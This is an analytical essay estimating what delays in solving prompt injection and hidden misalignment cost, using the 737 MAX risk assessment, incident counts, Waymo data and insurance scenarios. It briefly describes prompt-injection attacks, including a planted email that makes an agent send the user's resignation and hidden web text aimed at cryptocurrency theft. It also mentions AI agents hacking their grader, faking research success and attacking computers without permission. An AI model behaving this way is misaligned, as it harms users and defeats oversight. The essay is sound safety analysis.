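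One crash can be strong evidence that a probability estimate was wrong, though it cannot prove it. Suppose that in December someone had given the FAA's figure a 90 percent chance of being right and a 10 percent chance of being ten times too low. A crash within 97 days had at most a 0.9 percent chance at the FAA's rate and about a 9 percent chance at the higher rate. After the crash, this person should consider the two rates about equally likely.

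The MAX's overall record also suggests that the estimate was too low. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, puts that record at roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights. If each aircraft makes 1,500 two-hour flights a year, the FAA's estimate equals 0.05 to 0.07 per million flights, about 30 to 40 times lower. On the same assumption, the estimated risk to a passenger was 2 to 4 in 100 million per flight hour, well below the level at which passenger risk alone requires a defect to be corrected. The actual record implies a risk of about 1 in a million per flight hour, the level for urgent action. Two crashes are a small sample, and the first happened before the FAA had warned pilots, so the true gap may be smaller.

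### The inputs and the decision

The assumption about pilots is the most obvious possible source of the error. Expected crashes are proportional to the share of crews that fail, so if 10 crews in 100 fail instead of one, the FAA's estimate rises from 15 crashes to 154. The frequency of sensor faults may also have been wrong, and the crashes alone can't show how much each input contributed. But nobody had good evidence for the figure of one in 100. A 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, summarised by HSToday, found that the FAA had no quantifiable data on how pilots would react.

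The draft handbook tells analysts to check their inputs by using them to "predict" the past. By the end of October 2018, the MAX had made fewer than a million flights and crashed once. The FAA's later estimate would have predicted at most 0.07 crashes over those flights. This might have raised doubts about the estimate. The FAA could have answered that its November order had made pilots much more likely to respond correctly, but nobody knew whether it had.

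The decision itself left no room for the estimate to be wrong. Expected deaths would have reached 3 after about five to seven months at one failure in 100, close to the planned date of the fix, and after three or four weeks at ten in 100. A board that saw both results would have had good reason to ground the aircraft, or at least stop deliveries, until somebody had tested more pilots in simulators. It is also unclear whether the people with the power to ground the MAX ever saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not say which senior officials had known about it.

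### The National Academies review

Congress ordered an independent review of the method. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), describes the basic approach, including the chain of events and the multiplication of factors, as reasonable but makes 13 recommendations for improving it.

The FAA compared a single estimate with each guideline and gave no range. Engineers sometimes tested one input at a time but did not calculate how far the result could move if several inputs were wrong together. The National Academies recommend calculating a range. If the whole range is above or below the guideline, the decision is fairly clear. If the guideline falls within the range, the board should collect more data or rely more on safety margins and backup systems.

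TARAM also had no proper way to estimate how reliably pilots and maintenance crews perform their tasks. Nuclear engineers and NASA break a human task into small steps, take an error rate for each step from sources such as simulator tests, and adjust it for training, fatigue and stress. The National Academies note that older versions of these techniques work poorly in fast-changing situations, so they might not have produced a reliable figure for MCAS either. But using them would at least have required the FAA to explain where its figure of one in 100 came from.

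A related danger is treating connected events as independent. If a sensor fails once in 1,000 flights and pilots make a serious mistake once in 100, multiplying gives one combined failure in 100,000 flights. But a sensor failure may set off several alarms at once, which may make a mistake much more likely. If pilots then make a serious mistake one time in five, the combined failure happens once in 5,000 flights, 20 times as often as the first estimate.

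Nobody outside the team routinely checked the results, because the FAA had no documented process for independent review. After the engineer who developed TARAM retired, the agency had only one recognized expert on the method. The handbook had not changed since 2011, and some of its risk levels came from accident data for 2002 to 2006. The National Academies say that for a new aircraft or a rare fault, there is usually too little past experience to check an estimate against, which makes outside review more important.

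The 2025 draft follows part of this advice. It recommends testing high and low values for inputs that rest on judgment, including human reliability. But it discourages analysts from setting every input to its worst value, and tells them not to use deliberately cautious estimates, which could draw money and staff away from more dangerous defects. That is sensible for ranking defects if "best estimate" means the average over all plausible values rather than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that one crew in 100 fails, a 20 percent chance that ten do and a 10 percent chance that 50 do. The most likely failure rate is 1 percent, but the average is 7.7 percent, so using the average makes expected deaths nearly eight times as high.

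In 2026 the inspector general reviewed how the FAA had handled a defect in the MAX's engines that can let smoke into the cockpit. Investigators again found that the risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgment, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

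## How much later a solution comes when a year of work is lost

The FAA could plan around a date for the 737 MAX fix because Boeing already knew roughly what it had to build. Nobody has a schedule like that for solving prompt injection or hidden misalignment. Estimating the cost of losing a year of research requires deciding what would count as a solution and then working out how much later it would arrive.

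### What counts as solved

Developers can fully prevent SQL injection by writing database queries in a form that never lets the database treat a visitor's input as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for prompt injection, and David C wrote that one might never come. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In May 2026, six security agencies from five countries, including the US National Security Agency, issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), describes prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the language models at their core. A month later, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security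 non-profit OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

Developers have had more success in partly reducing the risk from prompt injection. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. New safeguards cut the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent, though the company says that even 1 percent is a meaningful risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result required two extra safeguards, which scan incoming material for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7 percent. Zero successes is a very good result, but a true rate of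 2.3 percent would still produce it about one time in 20, and real attackers will look for scenarios that the testers didn't think of.

It is hard to turn such results into a single value of f, the fraction of harm that a remedy removes. If harm is proportional to the success rate, the safeguards on Opus 4.5 give an f of just over 0.8. VentureBeat describes a test in which Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the attack success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them, which gives an f of only 0.27. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times even without safeguards.

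A workaround limits what an attacker can gain from a weakness without removing it. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts where possible, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks. David C recommends a stricter rule, under which an agent reading material from someone has only that person's permissions. These measures can work well, but users give up some of what agents could do for them. Suppose a workaround cuts the yearly harm from prompt injection from $100 million to $40 million, but users lose $50 million a year of useful work. A complete fix would end the remaining harm and let users drop the workaround, so a year's delay costs $90 million, not just the $40 million in harm from attacks.

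The solution date therefore depends on what "solved" means. Some browser agents may already have a remedy that removes 80 percent of the harm, but a complete remedy may never come. An estimator should choose a value of f and give the solution date for that value. If the 80 percent remedy is already in use and the next goal is 95 percent, a year's delay costs 15 percent of the original harm, or $15 million out of $100 million.

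### From discovery to use

The solution date also depends on how quickly people adopt a remedy. Adoption can be very fast when one company controls the product. OpenAI retrained its browser agent to resist newly discovered attacks, and every user had the new version by the time the company described the work.

A solution takes much longer to adopt when thousands of developers each have to change their own software. Security researchers described SQL injection more than a decade before its peak, but most developers protected their websites only after years of break-ins and leaks. David C worries that prompt injection could follow the same pattern. The protections he trusts most are limits on what an agent can do, which developers have to design into each application.

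If adoption always takes three years, a discovery that comes a year late delays the solution by a year. Fixed release dates don't change the average delay. Suppose a company updates its product every January. A discovery that slips from March to May is still released the next January, while one that slips from December to February is released a year later. Averaged over all possible discovery dates, a two-month slip still delays release by two months. But if developers will act only after a wave of break-ins, a remedy may go unused until then, and losing a year of research may make no difference.

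### The ratio of solution delay to work lost

The cost of losing a year of work depends on the delay in the solution date divided by the length of the work lost. The table applies three values of this ratio to a lost year, using the two invented examples of prompt injection harm. In the doubling example, the solution was due at the start of 2030, and the harm is spread evenly over that year.

| Ratio | Delay in the solution | Cost if harm is constant ($ million) | Cost if harm doubles yearly ($ million) |
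|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 80 | 640 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 months | 24 | 192 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is 1 if one team does all the work and each step depends on the one before, and 0 if another team would have found the same remedy by the same date or if slow adoption was the real obstacle.

Many cases probably fall in between, because research fields grow. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra dollar of research brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the field's annual spending when it finds the solution. Suppose spending grows by 25 percent a year and the field would otherwise solve the problem in five years. If the whole field loses this year's work, it has to make up that work at the end, when annual spending is about three times as high. This takes about a third of a year, a ratio of 0.33. If only one laboratory with a tenth of the field's budget stops for a year,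 the solution comes about 12 days later.

This assumes that the lost year doesn't slow the field's growth. If nobody trains new researchers that year and all later growth also slips by a year, the ratio goes back to 1. It can exceed 1 if a team breaks up and its replacements have to relearn what the team knew.

Postponing work is less harmful than losing it. If a funder saves this year's money and adds it to next year's budget, the field will have done the same total work by the end of next year. The postponement then matters only if the postponed work would have produced the solution before then.

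### Problems of unknown difficulty

For most open problems, nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take. Cotton-Barratt models this by assuming that a problem has a fixed difficulty. Once people have put in that much work, they solve it completely, and before that they have nothing. The difficulty could be anywhere between x, the least work that could plausibly be enough, and y, an upper limit. Since it might be 10 or 1,000 times the minimum, the model spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the difficulty:

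**chance of success by the time z units of work are done = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).**

Each doubling of the total work then adds the same amount to the chance of a solution. If y is 1,000 times x, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whether the field goes from 10 units of work to 20 or from 100 to 200.

Cotton-Barratt combines this with a growing field to get the value of an extra dollar:

**expected benefit per extra dollar = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z)).**

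Here B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is the field's current yearly spending, z is the total spent so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. The field's growth rate drops out because faster growth has two effects that roughly cancel. It brings the solution sooner, but it also makes a dollar spent today a smaller part of the total.

Cotton-Barratt uses nuclear fusion as an example, guessing that fusion power would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the field spends $5 billion a year, and that it has a 50 percent chance of success by the time its total spending reaches 100 times what it is now. With these inputs, an extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100.

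The formula also gives the ratio of the expected delay to the time lost, which is p ÷ ln(y/z). Losing the whole $5 billion would cost about $109 billion in expectation, the value of 0.11 years of fusion power. The ratio is therefore 0.11, so losing a year of work would delay fusion by about 40 days in expectation. The ratio doesn't depend much on the guess about difficulty. It would be 0.22 if the 50 percent chance came at 10 times the spending so far and 0.07 if it came at 1,000 times, so a hundredfold difference in the guess changes the ratio by a factor of three.

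The formula treats every year of delay as equally harmful, which is wrong when harm is growing quickly. It also describes a complete fix better than gradual progress, such as developers have made against prompt injection. It rules out the possibility that the problem is easy by assuming people would have noticed if they had already solved it, which may not be true of hidden misalignment. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* also points out that failure may mean either that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard, so the best strategy sometimes returns to approaches that have already failed.

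A simpler model gives a much higher ratio. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). It also guesses that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of that risk, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. Because the model treats progress as linear, a lost year delays the solution by a full year. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that diminishing returns might roughly cancel out the gains from having more researchers do more relevant work. That is possible, but AI safety has grown so fast that returns would have to diminish strongly for progress to stay linear.

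### Early work and late work

The value of a lost year also depends on what people would have done with it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave "nearsightedness" as the main argument for working late in a 2014 essay on reducing existential risk. He meant that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Researchers who start early may choose the wrong danger or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

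Other kinds of work are better done early. If people are heading in the wrong direction, it helps to find out before they have gone far. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner, and an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, Ord's term for stages that people have to complete in order, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason for starting early, because in examples from business a couple of years' head start usually seemed to be enough.

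Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's argument for early technical research, which is that it hedges against the danger arriving sooner than expected. If the danger does arrive early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each piece of work will have counted for more.

In 2014, the median expert in a survey Ord cites expected roughly human-level AI in about 2040, which left plenty of time to wait. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, now argues that the evidence can't pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work with that in mind. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when researchers can study systems that already misbehave. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time weren't capable of significant deception or of acting coherently as agents, whereas current models offer a great deal to learn from.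 If so, losing a year of technical research costs more now than it did then. (Bostrom's models also often favour a short pause late in development.)

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer modelled when a single funder should spend its money. In their model, savings earn interest but old research loses relevance, and the chance of a good outcome depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. They concluded that funders should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital a year. Funders were then spending at most 3 percent.

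Those percentages are now out of date. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as available to donors belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Their earliest scenario had AGI arriving around 2030, while Amodei worries that a misaligned swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. Cook and Corlouer expected the model's biggest weakness to be its poor handling of research by anyone other than the funder. The model also accounts only crudely for AI's help with research, and Cook thought about some of its roughly 40 inputs for only five minutes.

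One of those inputs is still useful because it casts doubt on Cotton-Barratt's arithmetic. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much research, because some of the work can't be done in parallel. Doing two years' research in one year then takes ten times the money. In the field that grows by 25 percent a year, five years of growth triples the budget but raises research output by only 40 percent, so making up a lost year takes 0.72 years instead of 0.33. Their 90 percent range for this input gives between about 0.5 and 0.9 years, so even the low end is well above Cotton-Barratt's 0.33.

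### If AI does the research

Losing a year of work now may delay a solution only briefly if AI systems can soon do safety research much faster than people. If AI lets the field work ten times as fast as today by the time it would have solved the problem, making up the lost year would take about five weeks. At a hundred times the speed, it would take less than four days.

There is some evidence for a speed-up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Safety research may not speed up by the same amount, but AI already does some of the work on prompt injection. For example, OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent. The model tries an attack in a simulator, reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. It found methods that OpenAI's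 tests with human attackers had not. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

This kind of research is easy to automate because its results are easy to check, such as whether the agent sent the letter. Research on hidden misalignment is much harder to check. An AI system with hidden aims might do the research badly on purpose or report a false success. In the incident that led Amodei to call for a slowdown, the agents also tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. If AI systems doing safety research behaved like that, their results would be of little use until people had checked them.

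Checking limits how much time automation can save. Suppose it takes up a fifth of research time today, people still have to do it, and AI makes everything else 100 times as fast. Research then goes only about 4.8 times as fast, and making up a lost year takes about 11 weeks, compared with about four days if checking sped up 100 times too. Better checking methods would raise that limit, so developing them is a poor choice of work to put off until AI can help.

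A low ratio can still mean a high cost, because the same progress in AI may increase the harm. If research is ten times faster by the solution date but prompt injection also does ten times as much harm per year, a lost year still costs $80 million. For hidden misalignment, the speed-up helps only if it comes before the dangerous systems do. The systems that can do the research may be the dangerous ones, in which case people need a way to check the systems' work before relying on it.

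## Measuring the harm an open AI safety problem does now

The estimate needs a harm rate as well as a solution date. In principle, people can already measure that rate for prompt injection. Counts of AI incidents are the easiest figures to find, but they are easy to misread.

### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm involving AI and merges reports of the same event into one entry. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The February 2026 roundup lists 108 for the following three months, the May roundup lists 109, and the August roundup lists 148, ending with Incident 1618.

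Part of this growth comes from how Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, looks for incidents. At least 15 of the latest 148 entries concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and searched older local coverage. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Atherton also told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some of the harm.

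Three things can therefore raise the count:

**recorded incidents = use × harmful events per use × share of those events that reach the database.**

The 2025 count was 55 percent higher than the 2024 count. If AI use doubled and the share of harm that gets recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22 percent. If use grew by only 20 percent and that share stayed the same, harm per use rose by 29 percent. If use doubled and the recorded share rose by half, harm per use fell by almost half. The count is consistent with all three cases, and only separate measures of use and reporting could distinguish them.

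The definition of an incident matters just as much. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects events automatically from the news, had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, about 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database. It includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, and one listed for 2 December is Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of AI use. MIT's tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by severity and type, which makes them easier to search but doesn't add the incidents that nobody reported.

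### Waymo, where somebody counts the miles

A count of incidents is much more informative when the amount of use is also known, as it is for driverless cars. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, its cars were in about 182 injury crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 1,023 over the same distance.

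The latest batch in the AI Incident Database has at least six entries about Waymo cars, including one that entered light-rail tracks and one that a flood swept into a waterway. Nobody could tell from these entries whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's total crashes will also keep rising as the company expands, even if its cars crash less often per mile.

The human crash rate is harder to estimate than Waymo's. US regulators estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, since the human rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the rate for Phoenix. The company accepts that no perfect comparison exists, but the reduction is large enough that a fair amount of error in the human rate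 would not eliminate it.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, judged that 159 of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough for a police report. Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise 50 and Zoox 10. But only Waymo's mileage was available, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo and couldn't tell whether Zoox was safer or much more dangerous.

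Waymo's figures exist because a federal order requires operators to report even minor crashes and because Waymo publishes its mileage. AI developers could similarly report incidents involving agents and publish how many tasks the agents carry out, which they can count from their logs.

### Exposure: how many tasks are at risk

For prompt injection, the unit of exposure equivalent to a mile is a task in which an agent reads material that an outsider could have written and can do something damaging, such as make a payment or send a file. An agent that reads web pages but can only write a summary is much less exposed.

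Surveys of AI adoption don't measure the number of exposed tasks. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* puts adoption at 88 percent of organisations and 53 percent of the population. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user, and so does a company that runs a million agent tasks a day. To calculate a worldwide total, we would need the main developers to publish task counts using the same definition. The estimate below uses invented figures of 3, 10 and 30 billion exposed tasks a year.

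### Frequency: how often a task ends in harm

Better data exist for the first step of an attack, which is planting the instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. (Two other sources brought their total to 15,387 injections.)

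Many of these injections are not attacks. The most common one tells the AI system to return random numbers, and thousands of others are attempts by website owners to protect their content or detect bots. Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, search-engine tricks and amateur experiments, with only a few attempts to steal data or delete files, though the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. An estimate of harm has to count any losses that result from these attempts, rather than the attempts themselves.

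Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether AI models follow the injections the researchers had found. Across 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed them up to 8 percent of the time when given a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify where the text comes from, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

These results allow a rough calculation for the open web. Suppose an agent reads ten random pages per task, one injection in 20 aims to do damage, the agent obeys 1 percent of those, and a quarter of the obeyed ones cause a loss. All of these except the 1 percent are invented. The frequency is then

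10 × 0.000008 × 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/4 = 0.00000001,

or one harmful incident per 100 million tasks. With 10 billion tasks, that is 100 incidents a year.

The true figure is probably higher. Both searches used an archive of the public web that leaves out most social media, and they would miss attacks that avoid the usual phrases. Agents also read emails, shared documents and code, where an attacker can choose the victim.

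### Why laboratory tests give no harm rate

Tests of AI agents produce far more alarming numbers. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents already in use, in which only 11 percent withstood a single hostile document. Using the other 89 percent as a harm rate would give 8.9 billion incidents for every 10 billion tasks a year.

An attack test measures how an agent responds to a document containing hostile instructions. To estimate harm from the result, an estimator also needs to know how often agents encounter such documents and how often following the instructions leads to a loss. Testers may use stronger attacks than most criminals do, but a criminal with enough money at stake may keep trying for longer than any tester. Attack tests are more useful for comparing the same agent with and without a safeguard, as Anthropic did with its browser agents.

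Near misses can help fill the gap. A near miss occurs when an agent obeys an injection but nobody loses anything, perhaps because the user cancels the payment. Suppose a developer finds from its logs that agents obey 200 injections per million tasks, and investigators find that one in 100 of these leads to a loss. The harm rate is then two losses per million tasks. The developer can notice a change in the rate of obeyed injections long before there are enough losses to show a trend.

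The weak point is the one-in-100 ratio, which may not hold for a different system. Waymo's figures show how much such a ratio can vary. Among human drivers in its comparison, about 5.7 percent of injury crashes were serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 182 injury crashes would have been serious, but about three were. Using a ratio from older software to predict losses from AI agents could likewise make the estimate too high or too low.

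Estimating a failure rate from near misses also requires knowing how much the systems were used. The incident Amodei described, in which agents attacked other people's computers without permission, showed that such a failure is possible. Estimating how often it happens would require knowing how many similar runs ended without trouble. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal AI incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report near misses. The database would give insurers some of the missing data on how often losses happen and how large they are, but incident reports alone would not measure how much AI systems are used.

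### Severity: how much an incident costs

The best-known severity figure comes from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Security incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all data breaches in the study. The sample consists of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*.

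Every organisation in the sample had already had a breach, so the study can't show how often breaches happen. The $5.89 million figure also doesn't describe a typical prompt injection, because somebody whose agent buys the wrong gift card would never appear in the data. Individual cases are often much smaller. In one AI Incident Database entry, a user reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens by sending an instruction in Morse code.

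Severity has to be averaged over the same incidents used to calculate frequency. If one harmful incident in 100 is a breach costing $5.89 million and the others cost $1,000 each, the average is about $60,000. If one in 1,000 is a breach, the average is about $7,000, and if one in ten is, it is about $590,000. The shares and the $1,000 are invented, and they affect the result far more than any uncertainty about IBM's average.

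### The estimate

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks a year | 3 billion | 10 billion | 30 billion | Invented |
| Harmful incidents per million tasks | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Invented, after the checks below |
| Average loss per incident | $7,000 | $60,000 | $590,000 | IBM's average with invented shares |
| **Harm per year** | **$2.1 million** | **$600 million** | **$177 billion** | |

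The central frequency is one per million tasks, 100 times the figure for the open web. The open-web figure gave 100 incidents a year, and if one in 100 of those is a costly breach, there would be only one costly breach a year worldwide. That seems too low. About one in five organisations in IBM's sample, or roughly 120, reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and if only a tenth of these were prompt injections, the sample alone would contain 12. The central frequency gives about 100 costly breaches a year worldwide, which is at least compatible with IBM's sample.

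The high column also looks implausible, because it implies 30,000 multimillion-dollar breaches a year, far more than the public record shows. The security non-profit OWASP used a dataset of 7,714 AI security incidents for its 2026 list of the ten biggest risks in language-model applications, according to Cyber Security News. Prompt injection came first, mainly because practitioners' votes made up about 75 percent of the ranking. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would have missed the top ten by incident count alone.

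The three factors are also unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest together. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to combine them on a logarithmic scale. The high values are 3, 10 and about 10 times the central ones. The base-10 logarithms of these multiples are 0.48, 1 and 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 1.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 30. This gives a range of about $20 million to $18 billion a year.

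That is still nearly a thousandfold range, and one measured value for exposure or frequency would improve it more than refining the arithmetic. The central figure should be quoted only with the range, because two of its three factors are invented. But the range does rule out some claims about the harm. Anyone who says prompt injection already costs the world $500 billion a year would need to identify breaches that account for the losses.

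### Harm that would have happened anyway

Some of this harm would remain even if prompt injection disappeared. A thief who can't trick an agent may send an employee a fake invoice instead. Attackers could also still exploit weaknesses outside the model. IBM found that attacks on AI systems often exploited familiar ones, such as badly configured cloud services, and that 92 percent of the organisations with such an attack lacked proper controls on access to their AI.

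IBM's averages give only a rough idea of how much this could matter, because the organisations that suffered prompt injections may differ from the rest. If every attacker who used prompt injection would otherwise have caused an average breach, the injection added only $0.9 million to the $5.89 million loss, or about 15 percent. If none of them would have found another way in, it caused the whole loss.

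Let a be the share of the harm that would not have happened by other means. If f comes from attack tests, as the fraction of injections that the remedy stops, then

**cost of a year's delay = f × a × harm per year.**

With a remedy that stops 80 percent of injections and the central estimate of $600 million, the cost is $72 million if a is 15 percent, $240 million if it is 50 percent and $480 million if it is 100 percent. If f comes from a study of actual losses before and after the remedy, it already accounts for attackers who switch to other methods, so multiplying by a would count them twice.

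Incident data also leave out what companies spend on defence. A remedy would save some of that money, just as a complete fix would let users drop their workarounds. OWASP explains the low number of recorded prompt injections by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". A problem can therefore have a high cost of delay and a low incident count. However, the practitioners' ranking should not be treated as a measure of harm, because the count would also be low if they were worrying too much.

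### Losses too rare to count

An attacker might find one hidden instruction that works on every copy of a popular agent and use it to empty a million bank accounts in an afternoon. Past incidents are little help in estimating the losses from such an attack.

Insurers handle such events by describing one in detail and working out what they would have to pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government organise this exercise for AI, modelled on the yearly "data call" of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under that program, insurers and the government share the losses from extreme attacks.

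Each year, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a scenario. In the 2026 one, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The office specifies the map coordinates, the kinds of buildings affected and how quickly the cloud service returns. Insurers estimate the total loss and divide it into categories, including what they and the government would each pay. A separate company combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

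Since 2017, insurers have had to answer unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90 percent answer. More than 700 took part in 2017, according to Carpenter and colleagues, compared with 57 firms in the 2023 scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

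Insurers estimating the harm from AI would start from policies they have sold. In the example of the emptied bank accounts, they could check which banks they cover and up to what amount, which is a better basis than one person's guess at the average loss.

However, the result is only a severity, so, as with Lassa-X, somebody still has to estimate the yearly chance of the event. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion loss would add $200 million a year to the expected harm, which is a third of the central estimate above. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting discipline would reduce the weight given to the least plausible catastrophes. That seems too optimistic, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and asks insurers what it would cost. Their expertise therefore helps mostly in estimating the loss and much less in judging whether the event could happen.

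The totals also cover only insured losses. If insurers respond to AI by excluding it from their policies, as CSIS fears, an equally harmful disaster will produce a smaller total. And 700 answers may contain less information than they appear to, because firms that use the same commercial model will share its errors. The analytics company Moody's is already developing a tool for assigning the losses to categories.

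Carpenter and colleagues think the greatest difficulty is that AI catastrophes are unpredictable. A disaster might be global or set off others, whereas the 2026 scenario covers one group of data centres and a cloud failure lasting up to a week. But they argue that many AI disasters would end in events whose losses insurers already know how to estimate, such as a large cyberattack. This is a good argument for trying the method on prompt injection, where the losses would mostly be stolen money, leaked data and interrupted business. It is weaker for hidden misalignment, because the worst outcomes could cost more than the insurance industry could pay.

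## Projecting how much AI will be in use while the problem stays open

Even a well-measured harm rate describes only the current year, but delaying a solution allows more harm in a later year. Estimating that harm requires projecting how much AI people will be using when the solution arrives and deciding whether harm will grow in proportion to use.

### Adding growth to the formula

The simplest assumption is exponential growth, in which use grows by the same factor g every year. If harm grows in step with use and the harm rate today is h₀, the rate after t years is h₀ × g^t. Adding this up over the year between T and T + 1 gives

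**cost of a slip from T to T + 1 = f × h₀ × (g^(T+1) − g^T) ÷ ln g.**

Suppose a problem does harm at a rate of $100 million a year today, a remedy would remove all of it (so f is 1), and the solution is delayed from year 3 to year 4. In the first row of the table, AI use grows as fast as the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres' electricity consumption to grow. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. Kitson's (2026) *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* reports that the agency's latest outlook projects about 1,000 TWh by 2030, or growth of about 16 percent a year.

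| Growth in use | Harm rate at year 3 ($ million a year) | Harm rate at year 4 ($ million a year) | Cost of the slip ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent a year | 154 | 178 | 166 |
| Doubles every year | 800 | 1,600 | 1,150 |
| Quadruples every year | 6,400 | 25,600 | 13,800 |

The highest cost is 83 times the lowest, although only the growth rate differs. The gap would be much smaller if the solution were due sooner. If it were due today and came a year late, the same growth rates would give costs of $108 million, $144 million and $216 million.

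The estimate also depends on which date the starting figure describes. If $100 million is the total for the coming year instead of today's rate, the slip costs $6.4 billion in the quadrupling case, less than half as much. Most published figures are totals for a year that has already ended, so the estimator has to bring them up to date.

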